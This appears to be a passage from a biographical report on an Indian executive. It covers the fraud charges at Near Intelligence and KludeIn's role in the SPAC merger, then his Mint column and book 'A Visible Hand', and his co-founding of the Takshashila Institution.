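On 27 January 2026, the SEC filed charges over at least $37.3 million of allegedly improper revenue. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Charges Ex-Near Intelligence CEO for Alleged Fraud* (2026) names Mathews, Agarwal and Kenneth Harlan, the former chief executive of MobileFuse, but not Ramachandran. The defendants in the complaint are those three men and MobileFuse. The SEC accuses Mathews and Agarwal of fraud, and Harlan and MobileFuse of helping them. It also alleges that Mathews spent over $300,000 of Near's money renting a luxury house. According to the SEC's case summary, *Anil Mathews; Rahul Agarwal; Kenneth M. Harlan; and MobileFuse, LLC* (2026), it is seeking fines for all the defendants and a ban on Mathews and Agarwal serving as directors or officers of public companies.

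The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York had already announced the indictment of the three men on 7 August 2025. Its announcement, *Executives Of Data Intelligence And Mobile Advertising Companies Charged*, put the inflated revenue at about $25 million. French police had arrested Mathews, Harlan was arrested that day, and Agarwal was still at large. Law360's *Data Co. Founder's $25M Fraud Trial Set For January* later reported that a Manhattan judge had set a trial date for Mathews, presumably in January 2027, and that he was negotiating a possible plea. The charges remain allegations, and the law presumes all three men innocent.

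The trustee pursuing claims for the bankrupt company also sued MobileFuse in September 2025, as Montgomery (2025) reported in *Near Ch. 11 Litigation Trustee Sues MobileFuse In Del*. The next month the trustee sued Near's auditor, UHY, alleging that it failed to notice the scheme and claiming losses of $400 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Firm UHY Sued by Near Intelligence Over Ex-SPAC Bankruptcy* (2025).

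Prosecutors treat KludeIn as one of the parties that Near deceived. They allege that Near inflated its revenue partly to attract a SPAC, and that KludeIn relied on the false figures when it considered the merger. The SEC also says that Mathews and Agarwal forged invoices and misled the auditors, which would have made the scheme hard for an outsider to detect.

Ramachandran nevertheless led the company that chose Near and recommended it to shareholders. KludeIn helped prepare the May 2022 investor presentation that emphasised Near's revenue. Near disclosed before the vote that about 30 per cent of that revenue came from one customer, MobileFuse, which was a good reason to look closely at the payments between them. KludeIn's managers may have done so and been shown false documents. Choosing Near still counts against their judgement. Investors who kept their shares probably lost almost everything.

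Ramachandran did not run Near after the merger. Mathews remained chief executive until November 2023 and was also chairman from April to September of that year. There is no evidence that Ramachandran held any other post there, although he could have had an ordinary seat on the board. KludeIn's sponsor company kept shares in Near, so he too may have lost money in the collapse.

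## The Mint column and the book A Visible Hand

Ramachandran's column for Mint, which HT Media launched in 2007, is called "A Visible Hand" and, according to CFA Institute, appears every two weeks.

The title *A Visible Hand* plays on Adam Smith's "invisible hand". In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Smith described a merchant who invests at home for his own security and profit, and is led by an invisible hand to benefit the public without meaning to. A visible hand is therefore someone directing the economy on purpose, usually the government, though the historian Alfred Chandler used the phrase in 1977 for the salaried managers of large companies. Ramachandran had been such a manager and wrote about government, so either sense would suit him. It is unclear from the title alone which he meant, or how much direction he thinks an economy needs.

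It is unclear when the column began or whether it still runs. Ramachandran was already writing it while he was chairman of RBL Bank, a post he left in May 2018. CFA Institute's biography described the column as current after KludeIn's listing in January 2021, but the biography may have been out of date, since it also said he had "recently" left the bank, more than two and a half years after he did. If it was correct and he kept to a column a fortnight, he wrote almost 70 between those two dates.

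### The book

Ramachandran's *A Visible Hand* is a 220-page paperback that combines columns from Mint with longer essays from Pragati, a magazine run by the think tank Takshashila. Takshashila's own press published the book, and a print-on-demand website sells it for 295 rupees. Editors at a national newspaper had already accepted the columns, but Ramachandran helped to start Takshashila, which published both the longer essays and the book. The publisher also wrote the sales description that praises his "trademark incisiveness".

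The book probably dates from between late 2014 and early 2016. Its author note lists him as the current chairman of RBL Bank, a post he took up in 2014. The note also lists him as a member of the advisory board of L Capital Asia, which became part of L Catterton in January 2016, but omits the more senior job he took at the merged firm that month. The book also covers the goods and services tax, which replaced many central and state taxes in July 2017, so if this dating is right, he wrote about the tax before India introduced it.

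Takshashila describes *A Visible Hand* as covering economic liberalisation, macroeconomic challenges, the ethics of governance, "Government 2.0", Indian political thought, national security and India's growth agenda. Liberalisation in India usually refers to the reforms that began in 1991, when the government removed many industrial licences and opened the country further to imports and foreign investment. The essays also discuss new industries, financial inclusion (getting bank accounts, loans and insurance to people who lack them) and how to run a space programme.

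The publisher names these subjects but does not give Ramachandran's conclusions on any of them. In an essay on liberalisation, for example, he could argue that India should go further or that it went too fast.

His career gave him first-hand knowledge of several of these subjects. When the book came out, he chaired a bank with a growing microfinance business and co-chaired Unitus Capital, which earned fees by raising money for microfinance lenders. He knew far more about financial inclusion than most columnists, but he also had reasons to want investors and regulators to view it favourably.

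### The Takshashila Institution

The Takshashila Institution trains people in public policy and publishes research on it. It lists Ramachandran as a co-founder, and CFA Institute adds that he is a fellow. The Times of India profile excerpted by Takshashila says only that an "interest in policy-driven change" led him to join its management committee. The two accounts are compatible, but neither explains what he did to help found the institution.

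He was one of several founders. *The Liberal Nationalism of Nitin Pai*, a 2023 interview with Takshashila's director on the podcast The Seen and the Unseen, names another, the economist Anantha Nageswaran, who was then the Indian government's chief economic adviser. Pai recalled long discussions with Nageswaran in Singapore about 20 years earlier. Ramachandran was working there for Morgan Stanley around that time and may have met them, but there is no direct evidence that he did.

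By 2023 Takshashila had taught more than 10,000 students and was adding about a thousand a year. It refuses foreign money and supports no political party. Pragati had closed by 2023. Ramachandran has taught an online graduate-level course on contemporary economics, quite possibly for Takshashila, though CFA Institute does not name the school.

In the interview, Pai explained why he chose to work on policy instead of charity. He used to tell Nageswaran, a generous donor, that a charity which feeds a city's children makes it easier for the government to neglect them and spend the taxes on something else. Nageswaran accepted the logic but kept giving, because he felt he should relieve suffering where he could. Pai now partly agrees with him. He said reform may take too long to help someone who is hungry now, so giving that person 100 rupees can be rational. He still thinks well-off Indians should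 work mainly on getting government, business and charities each to do their own jobs.

Ramachandran's best-known charitable project fits this approach fairly well. State governments ran and largely paid for the deworming programmes, so InKlude Labs and the other charities were helping the state do its job rather than replacing it. Ramachandran does not necessarily share Pai's reasoning, though, even if they founded a think tank together.
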